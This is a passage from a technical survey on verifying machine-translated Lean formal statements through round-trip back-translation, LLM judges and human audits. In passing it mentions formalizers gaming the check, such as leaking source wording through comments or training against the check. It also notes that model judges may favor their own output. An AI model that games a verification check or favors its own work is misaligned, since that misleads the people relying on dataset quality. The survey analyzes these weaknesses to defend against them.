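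The grades then become a score between 0 and 1. A single major inconsistency is meant to bring the score to 0, and a statement scores 1 only if every part matches perfectly. For the cases in between, let n be the number of parts, a the number that match perfectly and b the number with minor inconsistencies. LeanScorer gives the set of parts a weight of

- 0.9 · a/n if b = 1;
- (a/n) · (1 − 0.2b), or 0 if that is negative, if b is 2 or more.

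With four parts, one minor inconsistency gives a weight of 0.675 and two give 0.3. A formula called the Sugeno integral combines these weights with the individual grades, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Yu and colleagues set the passing score at 0.6. In the earlier example of x + y ≥ 2, the missing assumption that x and y are positive should count as a major inconsistency, so the statement would fail even if every other part matched.

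Like a round trip, LeanScorer separates reading from judging, but its first step uses only the English, while a round trip starts from only the formula. This keeps the formula from influencing the list of requirements, but it doesn't fully test how the parts fit together. Yu and colleagues found that some statements passed even though all the right conditions and conclusions were among their assumptions and their goal was just `True`.

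Later tests suggest that splitting the problem helps when the model stays the same. In *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026), experts labelled the output of two formalizers on 156 textbook theorems. When both checks used DeepSeek-V3.2, LeanScorer had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 89.4%, compared with 86.2% and 91.7% for an ordinary direct judge. In some of its mistaken rejections, LeanScorer had separately examined several Lean hypotheses that were needed together to express a single English condition.

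A stronger model can make up for the lack of such a procedure. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accepted a statement only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging it directly, both gave it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 cases. LeanScorer, still running on a version of DeepSeek-V3, agreed on 45 of them.

### Why the experiments disagree

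Part of the conflict comes from the metric. F1 gives no credit for correct rejections, so it favors lenient checks. On a test set that is half faithful, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.67, which already beats the round trip's 0.65. By macro recall, the round trip in *Mathesis* would have beaten the direct judge if more than about 60% of the test statements were faithful. (The direct judge's figures imply that the share was at most 73%.)

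But using F1 would not reverse the claimcheck result. On its Lean pairs, the round trip's F1 works out to about 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the direct judge with the list. The two experiments do differ in the round trip's recall, which was 50% in one and 87% in the other, and in the direct judge, which was too lenient in one and too strict in the other.

The type of error probably explains much of how strict a direct judge is. Wang and colleagues tested the same direct judges on errors that a model had planted and on natural ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 84.5% of the planted errors but accepted only about 78% of the faithful statements. On ConsistencyCheck, a benchmark with natural errors, it accepted about 98% of the faithful statements but caught only 49% of the errors. (These figures are derived from the published scores, assuming "positive" there means unfaithful, as the class ratios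 imply.) The same model was strict on planted errors, as in the claimcheck experiment, and lenient on natural ones, as DeepSeek-V3 was in *Mathesis*.

Some of that change may be due to the source of the statements. ConsistencyCheck draws on miniF2F and ProofNet, which a judge may have seen in training. *ReForm* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports 85.8% accuracy for its best direct judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

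Natural errors don't by themselves explain why the round trip rejected so many faithful statements. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, ran both methods on agent-written Lean versions of two textbooks. The direct judge accepted 58% of the statements from the numerical analysis book, and the round trip accepted 60%. For the combinatorics book, the direct judge accepted 82% and the round trip 81%. If round trips always rejected half of the faithful statements, the round trip should have accepted fewer statements than the direct judge on both books.

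The two methods accepted similar numbers of statements but often disagreed on individual ones. They gave the same verdict on 73% of the numerical analysis statements and 78% of the combinatorics ones. Unrelated verdicts at the same acceptance rates would have matched on about 52% and 70%. Meek and colleagues used different model families for the two judges, so some of the disagreement may come from the models rather than the methods. They checked 20 of the direct judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 18, but did not check the round trip's verdicts this way.

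A weak back-translator could explain the low recall in *Mathesis*, where DeepSeek-V3 did both the translating and the judging. (Using one model for both can cause other problems, which a later section covers.) In the claimcheck sweep, weak judges gained the most from a round trip, but Haiku 4.5 always translated for them. A weak back-translator is also more likely to lose a condition in a long problem, and many Gaokao problems are long, while the claimcheck statements are short. If each condition has a 95% chance of surviving translation, all of them survive 81% of the time in a problem with four conditions but only 60% of the time in a problem with ten.

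The comparison prompt probably matters too. Lean Workbook's prompt, on which *Mathesis* modeled its round trip, was strict about any difference. In an earlier prompt, Amster and colleagues told the judge to be strict and to prefer flagging a mismatch. They replaced it with a plain question about whether the texts express the same guarantee, alongside the list of harmless rewrites. A strict judge reading clumsy back-translations could easily reject half of the faithful statements.

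The most likely explanation is that the round trip did badly in *Mathesis* because the back-translator was weak and the comparison was strict, while natural errors made the direct judge look lenient. Nobody has run claimcheck's models and prompts on the *Mathesis* statements, which would test this explanation directly.

### Settings a developer can defend

The back-translator should not see the source text. This is the best-supported setting, because showing it the source let more wrong statements through in all four languages. File names and labels must be hidden too. The prompts in early claimcheck runs contained row names, such as `control__true_and`, that recorded how each pair had been made, and the team discarded those results. Comments and theorem names inside the formula can also leak the source, especially once a formalizer trains against the check.

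Hiding the formula from the judge is a good default, but in the theorem languages it raises recall and lowers specificity somewhat. Someone who cares only about precision could keep only the statements that pass both a round trip and a direct judge. In the numerical analysis book, each method accepted 55 to 57 of 95 statements, and 43 passed both. Hand labels are needed to tell whether the statements that passed only one are mostly wrong.

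The prompts for the back-translator and the judge should both list differences that don't matter, and the list should reflect the conventions of the formal library. Meek and colleagues' direct judge rejected a faithful definition of a power-bounded matrix, one whose powers all stay below some constant. The textbook said that a constant exists, whereas the Lean definition took the constant as a parameter, which is common in Mathlib. The judge's prompt should also include examples of differences that do matter. Meek and colleagues' prompt explained that an extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, not stronger, and that proving a result only for N = 2 does not generalize it.

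Finally, a developer should compare the round trip with a direct judge on output from the formalizer that will supply the dataset, and give the direct judge the same list. To find out which check is more accurate, people only need to label the statements on which the two disagree, because the others affect both scores equally. At the disagreement rates Meek and colleagues observed, that would be roughly 90 to 110 of every 400 statements. Estimating precision also requires labeling a random sample of the statements that both checks accept, to find errors that both miss.

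## When the same model family formalizes and translates back

Lean Workbook used one model both to formalize statements and to translate them back. This avoids training and running a second model, but it weakens the check if the model makes related mistakes in both directions.

### How shared errors get through

Let e be the share of compiling statements that are unfaithful, and q the chance that the back-translation of an unfaithful statement still reads like the source. Even if the judge compares the two English texts perfectly, a share e × q of all compiling statements will be unfaithful but pass.

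If the two models err independently, q is small, because the back-translator has to make a mistake of its own that happens to cancel the formalizer's. If both mistakes have the same cause, q can be close to one. Write ρ for the share of the formalizer's errors that the back-translator hides because of such a shared cause, and q₀ for the chance that it hides any other error by accident. Then

q = ρ + (1 − ρ)q₀.

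The table applies this to 1,000 compiling statements, using invented numbers. The formalizer gets 300 wrong, the check accepts 85% of the 700 faithful ones, and q₀ is 5%.

| Errors with a shared cause (ρ) | q | Wrong statements accepted | Acceptance rate | Errors among accepted statements |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.05 | 15 | 61% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.24 | 72 | 67% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 158 | 75% | 21% |

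The acceptance rate rises as the dataset gets worse, so a developer who watches only that rate will prefer the worst setup. Repeating the back-translation doesn't help much. Requiring three back-translations to all match reduces the number of wrong statements in the middle row only from 72 to 60, because repetition filters out statements that passed by chance but not those that passed because of causes shared by the formalizer and the back-translator.

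### Three kinds of hidden error

A round-trip check can miss an error when the back-translator misreads the formal statement in the same way as the formalizer. Zhang and colleagues give a textbook example, which says that a nonempty set of real square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version assumes that whenever A is in the set, so is `A⁻¹`. But Mathlib defines `A⁻¹` as the zero matrix when A has no inverse, so the theorem is false, because the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every assumption. A back-translator that also takes `A⁻¹` to mean an ordinary inverse will write "closed under inverses", which matches the source. People can easily make this mistake too. One of three human reviewers gave the statement 10 out of 10, while the others gave it 5 and 2. When asked to judge the statement directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 10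 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

**Silent repair.** A back-translator may produce a well-known theorem instead of the altered version it was given, as with the faulty Fermat statement. *Herald* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a topology exercise that asks for a proof that if a product of nonempty spaces is regular (a condition on how well points can be separated from closed sets), then each of the spaces is regular. The Lean statement was correct, but the back-translator, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, translated it as the converse, the standard textbook theorem that a product of regular spaces is regular. The check therefore rejected a faithful statement. If the source had been the standard theorem and the formalizer had reversed it, the same repair would have hidden the error.

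Another of their examples comes closer to that. The source exercise was to show that a closed subspace of a normal space is normal. The Lean statement didn't mention closed sets, but the back-translation began with "a closed subset of X". The theorem was named `munkres_32_1`, after the exercise's number in Munkres's topology textbook, so the model may have recognized the exercise from its name. The judge still rejected the statement because of other differences.

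Formalizers repair errors too. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot an incorrect English proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof, so the Lean code gave no sign that the original was wrong.

**Defects that don't show in prose.** Gao and colleagues also report an accepted statement for the exercise "Prove that x² + y² − 1 is irreducible in ℚ[x, y]", meaning that this polynomial in two variables can't be factored. With the theorem's name shortened, the statement is:

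```
theorem example_2 :
    Irreducible (X^2 + Y^2 - 1 : Polynomial ℚ) := by
  sorry
```

The formalizer never declared X and Y, so Lean treated them as arbitrary variables and inferred their type, polynomials in one variable with rational coefficients. The theorem now means that X² + Y² − 1 is irreducible for every pair of such polynomials. This is false: if X is 1 and Y is t, the expression equals t², which factors as t times t. But the natural way to read the formula aloud is still "x² + y² − 1 is irreducible". The only clue in the text is `Polynomial ℚ`, Lean's name for polynomials in a single variable with rational coefficients.

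This example is also an exception to the usual argument for trusting back-translation, which is that a formal statement spells everything out. *AIProver* (2026) concludes from this argument that a back-translator mostly fails by omission or loose paraphrase, which a judge can catch. This is reasonable for library theorems, which people have written and reviewed. But in a formalizer's output, Lean may have filled in a type that nobody wrote, or the formula may differ slightly from a theorem that the back-translator knows well.

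### What the experiments show

No published study appears to have measured how often a formalizer and a back-translator make the same error. The available experiments test related questions.

*FMC* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran three models on 100 olympiad problems. Each model formalized the problems and translated its own output back, and each of the three then judged the results. The table shows how many problems passed.

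| Formalizer and back-translator | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 | 31 | 54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 14 | 27 |

GPT-4o-mini passed 11 of its own translations, while DeepSeek-R1 passed 10 of them. Xie and colleagues suspect that using the same model to translate and judge inflated the higher figure. A difference of one problem in 100 is too small to show that, but the rest of the table gives their suspicion some support. GPT-4o-mini was much stricter than DeepSeek-R1 on the other two models' translations, and if it had been equally strict on its own, it would have passed only 6 or 7. The extra four or five could still be due to chance, and Claude shows no such pattern. It passed about a quarter more translations than DeepSeek-R1 did, both of its own and of DeepSeek-R1's.

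The experiment also can't show how much harm comes from using one model as both formalizer and back-translator, because every cell did so. Xie and colleagues describe one failure with DeepSeek-R1 as formalizer, back-translator and judge, on an inequality about the angle bisectors of a triangle. The Lean version didn't require the angles to add up to 180° and left out the question of when equality holds, but it still passed. The missing question should have been visible in the English back-translation, so either the back-translator supplied it or the judge overlooked its absence.

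In the claimcheck experiment, Amster and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash as both back-translator and judge. Macro recall differed by at most 1.1 points from when Claude Haiku 4.5 translated for the same judge. This suggests that a strong model can safely do both jobs, at least when the judge also sees the formula, as it did here. But Gemini had not written the statements, and most of the errors in them were planted, so there was no reason to expect them to match Gemini's own misreadings.

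In Gao and colleagues' audit, InternLM2 translated back both its own formalizations and those of the Herald model. Among the accepted statements, people found errors in 42% of those InternLM2 had written and 33% of those Herald had written. But InternLM2 is also the weaker formalizer, which would raise its error rate even if a fully independent model did the back-translation, and the samples are small enough that chance could explain the gap.

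Evidence on whether judges favor their own family is mixed. Amster and colleagues cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that model judges favor their own output. Zhang and colleagues' results for direct judges show no such effect. Their pair of judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 95.7% both on statements from an agent built on GPT-5.2 and on statements from Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic. Judging alone, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements from GPT-6 Astra, a later model from the same company, and the same share of those from Claude Opus 5.5.

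*INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of multilingual machinery manuals, reviews the longer record of round trips in ordinary machine translation. A bad translation can still produce a perfect back-translation, because the second translator can infer what the source must have said. Round-trip scores based on meaning agreed well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. The sentence-level result is the relevant one for a dataset filter, which has to judge single statements.

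### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to use a back-translator from another model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) indicates how much this might help. For 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, it reports how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The rate was about 40% for a typical pair from different companies and with different architectures, compared with 13% by chance. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On another leaderboard, Helm, the rate was already about 60% for models from different companies, and coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

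If formalization errors behave similarly, switching families removes some, but not most, of the shared errors. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even across companies, so the benefit may shrink as models improve. Switching is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. It is least likely to help with silent repair, since every large model has learned the famous theorems.

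A panel of several models has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one English sentence follows from another, which resembles the judge's task in a round trip. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, that is about 2.2, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation would bring it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. Some of those items may simply be disputable, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which human annotators disagreed.

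A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. A filter can instead require all models to agree, but this may reject few additional statements. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 statements that GPT-5.2 accepted.

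A back-translator can't restore a theorem it doesn't know, but even a small model may know the famous ones. InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, for example, translated a statement back into its textbook version. The small Haiku model did about as well as Gemini at translating in the claimcheck experiment, but a weak model can also know a famous theorem and read Lean badly, which is the worst combination. It is probably better to use a capable model and make it read literally. The developer can replace theorem names such as `munkres_32_1` with neutral labels, rename the variables, and ask for every assumption in order before the conclusion.

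The back-translator also needs information that isn't in the formula. Gao and colleagues found that models often invented meanings for Lean terms they hadn't seen defined, so the researchers supplied the definitions when translating Mathlib into English. In the polynomial example, Lean's `#check` command would print the theorem with X and Y listed as variables of type `Polynomial ℚ`. Setting Lean's `autoImplicit` option to false would also make undeclared variables cause a compile error.

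A rule-based back-translator avoids silent repair. The one in *Symbolic Informalization*, called Informath, converts Lean, Agda or Rocq into a simpler logical language, then applies a grammar. For example, it turns one formal statement about two odd integers, a and c, into English that ends "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b." However, somebody has to write a phrase for every term it covers, and those phrases can also hide errors. If the rule for `A⁻¹` is "the inverse of A", the English for the faulty matrix theorem will always look right. Informath can also treat all numbers up to the reals as one type, as textbooks do. This makes the English more natural but could hide the difference between 1/3 as a fraction and 1/3 as whole-number division, which caused the cube-root errors in Lean Workbook.

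### An experiment that would measure the effect

The experiment needs two formalizers from different families, A and B, working on the same source texts. A back-translator from each family then translates every statement that compiles into English, without seeing the source. One judge from a third family compares all the English texts. The errors have to be ones the formalizers made themselves, since planted errors don't reflect what a model tends to misread.

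Reviewers label every statement as faithful or unfaithful without knowing which model wrote it or whether it passed the round-trip check. Zhang and colleagues' audits, which used three blinded reviewers and a majority vote, are a good example to follow. The majority still accepted at least three statements that checks in Lean later showed to be unfaithful, so reviewers should use Lean to test doubtful cases.

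For each formalizer, the analyst counts how many more of its unfaithful statements pass with the same-family back-translator than with the other one. The average of the two differences is the effect of sharing a family. A's back-translator might hide more errors regardless of which formalizer made them, but this would raise one difference and lower the other by a similar amount, so averaging largely cancels it. The same calculation on faithful statements would show whether a shared family improves recall, as it might if a model reads its own style of Lean more accurately.

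Suppose the choice of back-translator changes the verdict on a fifth of the unfaithful statements. With 200 unfaithful statements from each formalizer, the 95% margin of error on that effect would be about 4 percentage points. If 30% of compiling statements are wrong, people would have to label about 1,330 to find the 400 needed. Finding enough errors is harder with the strongest current models. The errors that Zhang and colleagues' review found in Claude Opus 5.5's rejected statements came to only 1.4% of everything that compiled. That figure is a lower bound, but at that rate people would have to label nearly 29,000 statements to find 400 errors, so the source texts should be harder than undergraduate textbooks.

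To separate the causes, reviewers should read the stored back-translation of every error that passed. They should record whether it repeats a misreading, silently repairs the theorem, misses a hidden defect by taking the formal statement at face value, or is accurate but differs from the original in a way the judge missed. A second run with neutral theorem names and renamed variables would show how much of the silent repair depends on the model recognizing the text.

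## How many wrong statements survive: human audits

In three audits, human readers found that about 10% to 40% of the statements that had passed a round-trip check were wrong. The table gives the counts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current formalizers make far fewer mistakes.

| Source texts | Formalizer | Judge | Accepted statements examined | Wrong | Share wrong (95% interval) |
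|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofNet exercises | Herald | DeepSeek Chat v2.5 | 151 | 50 | 33% (26–41%) |
| ProofNet exercises | InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | DeepSeek Chat v2.5 | 72 | 30 | 42% (31–53%) |
| Olympiad problems | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 43 | 13 | 30% (19–45%) |
| Olympiad problems | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 7 | 23% (11–40%) |
| Olympiad problems | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 23 | 43% (30–56%) |
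| Forum problems (Lean Workbook) | InternLM-Math-Plus-20B | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 95 | 10 | 11% (6–18%) |

### How the audits worked

For the ProofNet audit, Gao and colleagues had each formalizer translate each of the 185 validation exercises 128 times. InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B wrote all the back-translations. Human experts then read the first passing attempt at each exercise. They marked it correct if it accurately reflected the exercise, accepting any mathematically valid reading of an ambiguous one. Of Herald's 151 accepted statements, 101 were correct, 24 had minor errors and 26 had major errors. The counts for InternLM2 were 42, 12 and 18.

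The audit also shows how much a pass rate can overstate a formalizer's ability. Herald scores 82% on this benchmark, which counts an exercise as formalized if any attempt passes the check, but the experts confirmed a correct statement for only 55% of the exercises. For InternLM2, the figures are 39% and 23%. Herald is well ahead on both measures, so the check still ranked the two formalizers correctly.

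The second audit, by Xie and colleagues, covers the 58 statements that compiled when DeepSeek-R1 formalized their random sample of 100 olympiad problems. The paper gives each judge's accuracy, precision and recall instead of counts, but only one set of counts fits those percentages. By those counts, 32 statements were faithful and 26 were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 as judge rejected 13 of the wrong statements, GPT-4o-mini rejected 19, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 3. With Claude as judge, the check lowered the share of wrong statements only from 45% to 43%.

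The labels in that audit come from what the paper calls manual analysis, but it doesn't report who did the labelling, how many people took part or what counted as an error. The sample also included geometry, which the team later dropped from its dataset because models formalized it so badly, so the finished dataset may be cleaner than the sample. The 81.74% that Xie and colleagues report as the dataset's semantic accuracy is the share of problems for which at least one statement passed the check. In the 100-problem sample that share was 43%, and only 30% of the problems had a passing statement that was faithful according to the hand labels.

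Lean Workbook's own accuracy check produced a much lower error rate, but its estimate is the least certain of the three. Ying and colleagues sampled ten problems from each of the three largest topic tags and five from each of 13 smaller ones, and judged 85 of the 95 correct. Weighting each tag by its size gives the published accuracy of 93.5%, or 6.5% wrong. The three largest tags carry 88% of that weight, so the estimate depends mainly on 30 problems, two of which were wrong. The 95% interval for those 30 alone is 2% to 21% wrong.

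The team also replaced sampled problems whose tags seemed unsuitable. This is harmless if mistagged problems are translated as accurately as the rest, but a model that tagged a problem with the wrong topic could easily have mistranslated it too.

### What gets through

Gao and colleagues called an error minor if changing one definition or one logical relation would fix it. This measures the work of repair. It says little about the harm done if nobody repairs the statement, as one of their examples shows. The exercise asks for a proof that 1729 is the first positive integer that can be written in two ways as a sum of two different integer cubes. The Lean version, slightly rewritten, is:

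```
theorem example_3 :
    IsLeast {n : ℕ | ∃ p q r s : ℤ, p ≠ r ∧
      n = p^3 + q^3 ∧ n = r^3 + s^3} 1729 := by
  sorry
```

The experts objected that p³ + q³ and q³ + p³ count here as two different ways. The statement is also false because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0 = 0³ + 0³ = 1³ + (−1)³, so the smallest member of the set is 0. (The exercise is also flawed, since 91 = 3³ + 4³ = 6³ + (−5)³. The famous fact about 1729 concerns positive cubes.) A prover cannot prove this theorem, and a formalizer trained on the pair learns a bad translation. In another minor error, the Lean statement gave only the converse of what the exercise asked.

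Counting only major errors lowers Herald's error rate from 33% to 17% and InternLM2's from 42% to 25%. Anyone quoting an error rate therefore has to say which errors it includes.

One of the major errors was a file with no theorem. The exercise was about normal subgroups of a solvable group, and the formalizer wrote the problem and a proof sketch as Lean comments. Lean ignores comments, so the file compiled, and the output passed the comparison because the comments leaked the problem's wording. Deleting all comments before back-translation and rejecting any file that does not declare a theorem are simple ways to prevent this leak.

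A statement in the olympiad dataset comes close to this. The problem is to count the ways a certain trick can work when a magician distributes 100 numbered cards among three boxes. The Lean version defines the boxes as three empty sets, marked as a placeholder in a comment, and then states that all three are nonempty. This is false, and the number of ways does not appear anywhere in the statement.

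Many problems ask for a value without giving it, so the formalizer has to supply the answer. Xie and colleagues show an olympiad problem that asks for f(240), where the formalizer wrote 38808 instead of the correct value, 388. Even if the back-translation reproduces the formula perfectly, the judge can't compare the number with the source, because the source doesn't give the answer. An auditor has to solve such problems or look up the answers.

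### Why the figures differ

The most important difference between the datasets is probably how many of the candidates were faithful before filtering. In the olympiad audit this was 55%, and DeepSeek-R1's check had a recall of 94% and a specificity of 50%. If those two rates stayed the same, the formula for precision gives very different error rates for different formalizers:

| Candidates faithful before the check | Wrong among accepted |
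|---:|---:|
| 25% | 62% |
| 55% | 30% |
| 95% | 3% |

Specificity would probably fall, because a strong formalizer's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to see. But with 95% of the candidates faithful, even a check that caught no errors would leave only about 5% wrong.

Harder source texts lower the share of statements that are correct before filtering. Lean Workbook consists largely of short inequalities and algebra problems, whose formal versions need few definitions, while ProofNet exercises draw on analysis, abstract algebra and topology. Lean Workbook's judge was also strict, rejecting 72% of the statements that compiled. The procedure behind the ProofNet figures gave every exercise up to 128 chances to pass, which lets in more errors, as the next section explains.

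The quality of the check also matters. Zhang and colleagues used two direct judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which let far fewer errors through on statements from four university textbooks. An expert checked 70 randomly chosen statements that the GPT-5.2 agent had written and both judges had accepted, and confirmed 67 of them, an error rate of 4% (95% interval 2–12%). For Aristotle, three blinded reviewers confirmed 44 of 46, also a 4% error rate.

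Those low rates are partly due to the check itself, not just an easy starting point. The check rejected 67 of the agent's 198 compiling statements, and a majority of the reviewers agreed that 54 of the 67 were wrong. If 4% of the 131 accepted statements were also wrong, about 60 of the 198 (30%) were wrong before the check, and the two judges removed roughly nine tenths of those. DeepSeek-R1's round trip removed only half of the errors in the olympiad sample, but the newer judges, the different problems and the different kind of check could each explain part of the difference.

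The latest formalizers produce much better statements to begin with. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate all 227 textbook statements in one attempt each, without tools. Together, the models produced 432 statements that compiled. GPT-5.2, the sole judge, rejected 54 of these, but two stronger models later reviewed the 54 and found only four translation errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted statements, so their error rate is unknown. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. No published audit appears to cover statements that came from models of this generation and passed a round-trip check.

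### How far to trust the labels

An audit's reliability depends on its labels, and the error rate it finds can depend more on the standard for a faithful statement than on the choice of check. The clearest evidence concerns the 859 pairs of an English problem and a human-written formal statement in ConsistencyCheck, the benchmark from *ReForm*. Expert annotators labelled each pair as consistent or inconsistent.

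Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, sampled 150 pairs that the benchmark had labelled consistent and 150 that it had labelled inconsistent, and examined them again. Claude Opus 5.5 first classified each pair without seeing the old label, and the team confirmed every classification. They counted a formal statement as consistent only if it restated the text, apart from conversions that a reader sees at a glance. None of the inconsistent labels changed. The 150 pairs labelled consistent divided as follows.

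| Relation to the text | Pairs | Error rate if this row and those below count as wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restates it | 94 | |
| Equivalent, but only by an argument | 36 | 37% |
| Depends on a reading or assumption that the text does not state | 12 | 13% |
| Not equivalent | 8 | 5% |

Of the 56 pairs whose labels changed to inconsistent, only eight are wrong by nearly any standard. One of the eight concerns two permutations that move no element in common and whose product is the identity. The Lean version instead requires each element to be moved by exactly one of them. No two permutations with that product can satisfy this, so the theorem is vacuous.

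Whether the 12 pairs in the third row count as errors depends on the auditor's policy. One exercise is to show that normal operators on complex inner-product spaces always have square roots. The Lean statement adds the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The textbook assumes this throughout, but the extracted exercise does not include it. Zhao and colleagues therefore count the addition as an error, but an auditor who treats the textbook as the source would call the same statement faithful.

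A direct judge running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepted 169 of the 300 statements. Of those, 27 (16%) were wrong by the original labels and 75 (44%) by the new ones. The relabelling also changed which check looks more accurate. A more elaborate check built by Zhao and colleagues was 81% accurate on both sets of labels, while the direct judge fell from 88% on the original labels to 75% on the new ones. Zhao and colleagues designed their check around the same strict criterion and confirmed the new labels themselves, so this comparison needs independent labels before anyone relies on it.

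Blinded reviewers disagree even when they have the same task. In the audit of Aristotle's output, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. On 69 statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected, where difficult cases are concentrated, pairs agreed on 70% to 75%, and Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was only 0.12 to 0.27. Some disputes were about convention. One Lean statement was that a map between monoids is injective, and it used a Mathlib object whose type already guarantees that the map is a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected it and one accepted it, apparently because they disagreed on whether a property supplied by the type counts as stated.

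In other cases, most of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers were wrong to accept an unfaithful statement. One such statement omitted the assumption that a ≤ b, without which it is false. Another required an isomorphism between a group and a monoid that cannot be isomorphic to any group.

An example in the Lean Workbook paper contains a similar slip. Ying and colleagues ran their pipeline on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, checked the 23 statements that passed, and kept 21 as correct. One of these is about a society whose 1,978 members come from six countries and are numbered 1 to 1978. The task is to prove that some member's number is the sum of the numbers of two members, not necessarily distinct, from the same country. The Lean version numbers the members from 0, so it should require `i + k + 1 = j`, but it requires `i + k = j + 1`. Setting i = 1 and k = j satisfies that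 equation for every j, which leaves almost nothing to prove.

Experts make such mistakes too. According to *ReForm*, 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet contain a semantic error. The ProofNet figure is higher than Herald's 33%, but the two are not strictly comparable because different people applied different criteria to different subsets. Lean Workbook's formalizer started from pairs in both collections, so it probably learned from some faulty examples, though this depends on which editions the team used.

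*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful effort so far. Over ten months, mathematicians with Lean experience formalised the main results of 50 Annals papers. They reviewed each statement in depth for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and departures from the paper. Then they had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit every file, telling the models to test special cases and look for an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof.

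The AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations, or 22% (95% interval 13–35%). Another seven matched their papers, but the papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. For example, one published bound contains the logarithm of a quantity that the theorem allows to equal 1, and the inequality fails when the logarithm is 0. The team corrected everything before release. By early October 2026, other groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, and nobody had reported a further mistake.

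Browning and colleagues also cite the larger FormalConjectures collection, which had 3,604 statements and 511 merged fixes for misformalizations at that time. This suggests that people keep finding mistakes long after a collection is opened to public correction. The two counts don't give an error rate, because one fix may cover several statements and one statement may need several fixes.

AI auditors miss errors as well. Zhang and colleagues tested a review in which Claude Opus 5.5 examined each rejected statement with access to Lean and GPT-6.1 Sol then checked its conclusion. Of the 57 statements that the human majority called unfaithful, the review flagged 47. It also flagged four of the 12 that the majority called faithful, and Lean confirmed that two of those four were wrong. People and models evidently miss different errors, so an audit should use both.

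### An audit procedure

The following procedure for mathematical statements avoids most of the weaknesses described above. Program specifications need their own tests, which a later section covers.

1. Write the labelling rule before anyone reads a statement. It should say whether the source is the extracted sentence or the book it came from, whether a statement that is equivalent only by an argument counts as faithful, and whether a property supplied by a type counts as stated.
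2. Draw a simple random sample of accepted statements and keep every item drawn. If the dataset contains several statements per problem, draw problems first and then one statement from each, because the same mistake often recurs across versions of a problem.
3. Draw a second random sample from the statements that compiled but failed the check, and shuffle the two samples together.
4. Give each item to two readers who work separately. They should see the source, the formal statement and the relevant library definitions, but not the back-translation, the verdict or the name of the formalizer. Remove comments and replace descriptive theorem names. Let the readers run Lean, so that they can inspect inferred types and try small cases.
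5. Have a capable model audit the whole sample as well, with access to Lean. A person should confirm every error it reports.
6. Let a third reader settle disagreements, and publish how often the first two readers agreed.

The classes used by Zhao and colleagues are a better starting point for grading severity than "minor" and "major", because each one describes how the statement relates to the text. The last class, "not equivalent", is worth splitting into statements that are true but different and statements that are false, vacuous or empty. A prover can still learn from the first kind, but the second kind wastes proving time or teaches the prover to exploit contradictions. Machine tests can find many of the second kind without a reader, as a later section describes. Defects in the source text need a separate flag, since the formalizer did not cause them.

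With these classes recorded, anyone can recompute the error rate under a stricter or looser standard. It should always come with an interval. The Wilson interval works well for the small samples and low error rates typical of these audits. If a share p̂ of n sampled statements is wrong, the 95% interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Ten errors in 100 statements give an interval of 5.5% to 17.4% for the true error rate. Forty errors in 400 narrow it to between 7.4% and 13.3%. If the readers find no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, so it takes about 300 clean statements, rather than 100, to support a claim that less than 1% of a dataset is wrong. The formula assumes a simple random sample and correct labels, and it does not account for errors that all the readers miss.

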